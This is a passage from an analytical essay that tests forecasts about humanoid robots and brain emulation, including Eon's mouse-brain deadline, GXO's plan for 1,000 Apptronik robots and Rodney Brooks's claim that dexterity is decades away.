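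Once a laboratory method works, major refinements often arrive every six months or so. Someone who watches robots improve at that rate may mistakenly expect factories to adopt them just as quickly. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and rode in a predecessor of Waymo's cars in 2012. By the time he wrote the essay, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. A passenger in 2012 could have been right that the car worked but wrong by many years about when most people would use one.

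The time scales are a useful warning but a poor way to predict dates, because the answer depends heavily on when you start counting. Waseda University built a humanoid in the early 1970s, while robots that learn from web data and human video are only a few years old. The research stage is long over if you count from the Waseda robot, but has barely begun if you count from the newer ones.

Brooks also chose the examples himself. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, he called this the "this time is different" mistake and said everyone in his examples had made it too. That is a fair reason for caution, but a list of slow technologies can't show that none are fast. Chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people within about three years. He could answer that using a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a business around one, and reorganising a business is the better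 comparison for humanoids.

Some milestones don't need all four kinds of progress. One laboratory could produce the first mouse emulation without mass production, so the last two rows of the table don't affect its date.

### Eon's mouse brain

The Decoder reported that after announcing its simulated fly in March 2026, Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading* gives the same deadline but describes the goal as simulating the mouse's entire connectome. Andregg's announcement called the fly "just the beginning" and gave no date for a mouse. The deadline of about March 2028 therefore rests on reporters' paraphrases, which don't make clear what Eon would have to achieve by then.

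A program with 70 million simple neurons and partly guessed wiring is clearly feasible, since the Fudan team has simulated 86 billion. Eon could call such a program a mouse emulation and say it had met its deadline. A validated emulation would need a complete map, correct rules for the neurons and tests against real mice.

Eon has no mouse result yet, so the main evidence that it can produce a virtual mouse is its virtual fly, which relied on ready-made movements. Andregg acknowledged that Eon couldn't trace the fly's motor neurons because the map left out the body, and said the company planned to scan both brain and body. That would remove one shortcut but add work. If Eon does show a virtual mouse, the first thing to request is a run with the mouse's wiring shuffled, followed by one with a short script in place of the brain.

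The deadline looks least plausible when compared with the pace of brain mapping. The largest detailed map covers about 0.2% of a mouse brain. Gizmodo reports that the map took researchers nine years and covers the mouse's whole visual system, but the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes it as a portion of the visual cortex. Mapping the whole mouse brain would require a 500-fold increase, so the mapped volume would have to double every 2.7 months to get there in 24 months.

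Scanning alone would take about 80 microscope-years with the fastest electron microscopes. Forty of them running nonstop from the first day would finish at the deadline, leaving no time for tracing, building or testing. Newer light microscopes could be faster, but nobody has used them to map a whole mouse brain.

Recording living neurons may take even longer. According to the Allen Institute, the number researchers can record at once in small animals has grown about 100-fold in 25 years. At that pace, going from one million neurons to 70 million would take about 23 years. No one has yet shown how to build an accurate emulation without recording every neuron, though it may be possible.

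None of Eon's deadlines has passed yet, so its record consists mainly of an overstated announcement about a fly. It also had an obvious interest in attracting attention. TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026), a summary of an interview with Eon's co-founder, says that the company was beginning to raise money. The summary appears to be machine-made and misspells Eon's name, so it is weak evidence. Untapped Ventures, which invested in Eon, argues that AI can cut the cost of proofreading maps 1,000-fold. Even if that is right, somebody still has to scan the brain. The investor also refers to the "completion of a mouse brain map" with about 75 million neurons, but no such map exists.

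The probability of a validated mouse emulation by March 2028 therefore seems well below 1%. A complete set of mouse-brain images, detailed enough to trace every synapse, would be a good reason to raise that estimate if it appeared by spring 2027. Without those images by then, meeting the deadline would be practically impossible. A model that correctly predicted what happened when outside researchers silenced neurons in real mice would be a much stronger reason to raise the estimate.

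### GXO's thousand robots

In November 2026 the logistics firm GXO signed an agreement with Apptronik, a Texan company that makes a humanoid called Apollo. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that trials in working warehouses will begin in 2027 and cover picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes. The companies will assess each use against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. If the robots meet the targets, the companies "intend to progress toward" using up to 1,000 over four years, starting in North America in late 2027.

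商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the agreement as a letter of intent under which GXO would lease the robots. GXO could end up using none of them without breaking the agreement. A thousand robots is also a modest number for a company with over 1,000 sites and 150,000 employees. Even if each robot did the work of two people, they would do only about 1.3% of the company's work.

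News reports can also make a planned deployment look like a current one. GXO plans to start using Agility's Digit at two more American sites in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). The trade journalist Peachey (2026) covered the same plan under the headline *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*, which readers could easily take to mean that the robots were already there. 商傳媒 lists North Carolina and Tennessee, the states with the new sites, among the places where GXO has used Digit since 2023.

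The most impressive performance figure is Apollo's 96% of human efficiency in tests such as kitting (gathering the items that belong in a set). 商傳媒 attributes its account to unnamed foreign media and doesn't report the number of trials, the failures or whether a remote person helped. These missing details matter more because, if Apollo worked at that speed by itself, it was far ahead of the 30% to 50% that UBTECH's executive gave for the Walker S2.

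A useful test is to replace the humanoid with a simpler machine. *GXO CEO* (Brady, 2026), based on an interview with chief executive Patrick Kelleher, reports that GXO is trying humanoids with legs and humanoids on wheels, and plans to introduce self-driving pallet carriers, robot arms and automatic sorting equipment from early 2027. If a warehouse becomes more productive, some of the gain may come from this other equipment. A fair trial would compare Apollo with a wheeled, two-armed robot on the same job. For scale, the logistics company GEODIS (2022) signed a deal to have 1,000 simpler wheeled robots in its warehouses within two years.

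The slow step is probably making the robots reliable at one warehouse job after another. *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a site that Apptronik opened in July to collect real-world training data, which suggests that Apollo still needs a lot of training. GXO's experience with Digit gives a rough idea of the pace. Digit was working at one site when GXO signed a multi-year contract with Agility, and the two companies said they would expand its use to meet demand (GXO, 2024). The next two sites come about two and a half years later. If GXO had 20 Apollos at the end of 2027, the fleet would have to grow about 3.7-fold every year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030.

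Apptronik gains from a large headline number, and GXO gains from looking innovative. Rallies' *Apptronik Secures $520M Series A-X Extension, Brings Total to $935M with GXO* lists GXO among Apptronik's investors. If that is correct, GXO is a less independent judge of the robot than an ordinary customer. But Kelleher has admitted on an earnings call that humanoids had not yet produced a clear return, and an executive has little reason to make that up. GXO (2024) was also restrained, calling its first project with Apptronik an "early-stage proof-of-concept", and two and a half years later the companies are still planning trials.

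A few Apollo robots will probably be doing paid work for GXO by the end of 2028. A thousand by late 2030 seems unlikely, with perhaps one chance in four. A firm order for several hundred robots, or published trial results that report hours worked, failures and human help, would justify a higher estimate. If GXO were still using fewer than 50 at the end of 2028, a thousand by late 2030 would look unrealistic.

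### "Human-level dexterity is decades away"

Sceptical claims need the same checks. In his September 2025 essay, Brooks wrote that humanoids won't be able to take over people's manual jobs for decades. He also wrote that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, which means after September 2035. When a reader asked whether slower robots could still be useful, he answered that he was arguing only that current approaches can't learn the tasks, not about speed.

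Brooks could easily be right that training on video won't work but wrong that humanoid robots are decades away. If the method fails, a company could add touch sensors and succeed a few years later. To conclude that success is decades away, Brooks has to assume that a better method is still near the start of its 10 to 20 years of research. Gloves that record touch already exist, so some of that time may have passed.

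Much of Brooks's argument depends on touch being essential. One reader objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that factory work and nursing require kinds of dexterity she doesn't have. That is a good answer to the claim that robots can do everything without touch, but they could still do a lot without it. The results of the replacement test are also mixed. Touch data helped the robot in *OSMO* wipe a surface, but the robot in *EgoScale* separated playing cards without touch data.

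Sceptics should also say in advance which tasks robots will fail at. Brooks said that any eight-year-old can do Holson's fifteen chores, and that it would be easy to think of another fifteen or thirty. Robots did most of Holson's within three months. This did not refute Brooks's broader claim, because the robots were narrowly adapted to those chores, but the speed should have surprised anyone who thought such chores were decades away.

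The slowest step is probably developing a jointed hand fit for factory work. The two-fingered grippers that factories still use date from the mid-1960s. Kelleher told Brady that a new ability to spread and close the fingers would be "game-changing", and some of the humanoids at GXO can now sort lipstick, but neither shows how long such a hand lasts.

"Decades" also implies a slow rate of improvement. Brooks's rule is that each further nine of reliability, a tenfold cut in failures, takes ten years. That is the same as halving failures about every three years. If failures halved every year instead, a tenfold cut would take just over three years. There is too little public data on robot hands at work to say which rate is closer to the truth.

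Brooks sells wheeled robots, so he gains if customers doubt humanoids, but the companies promising humanoids have far more money at stake. His forecasting record is stronger evidence for his doubts about two-year promises than for a claim about the 2040s.

Confirming a claim that something is decades away would take decades, so readers need an earlier test. Brooks's example of pulling the right object out of a bag by feel would make a good one. "Decades" would look far too pessimistic if, by the end of 2030, a robot could do this in 95 of 100 attempts, with bags and objects chosen by outsiders, and factories could buy jointed hands that lasted a year of normal shifts. If neither had happened by 2035, Brooks's case would be much stronger.

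GXO's warehouses may provide an earlier test of his ten-year claim. If GXO reports a profit from robots that pick and pack varied goods before September 2035, he will have been too pessimistic about minimal dexterity, whether or not robots reach human-level dexterity.
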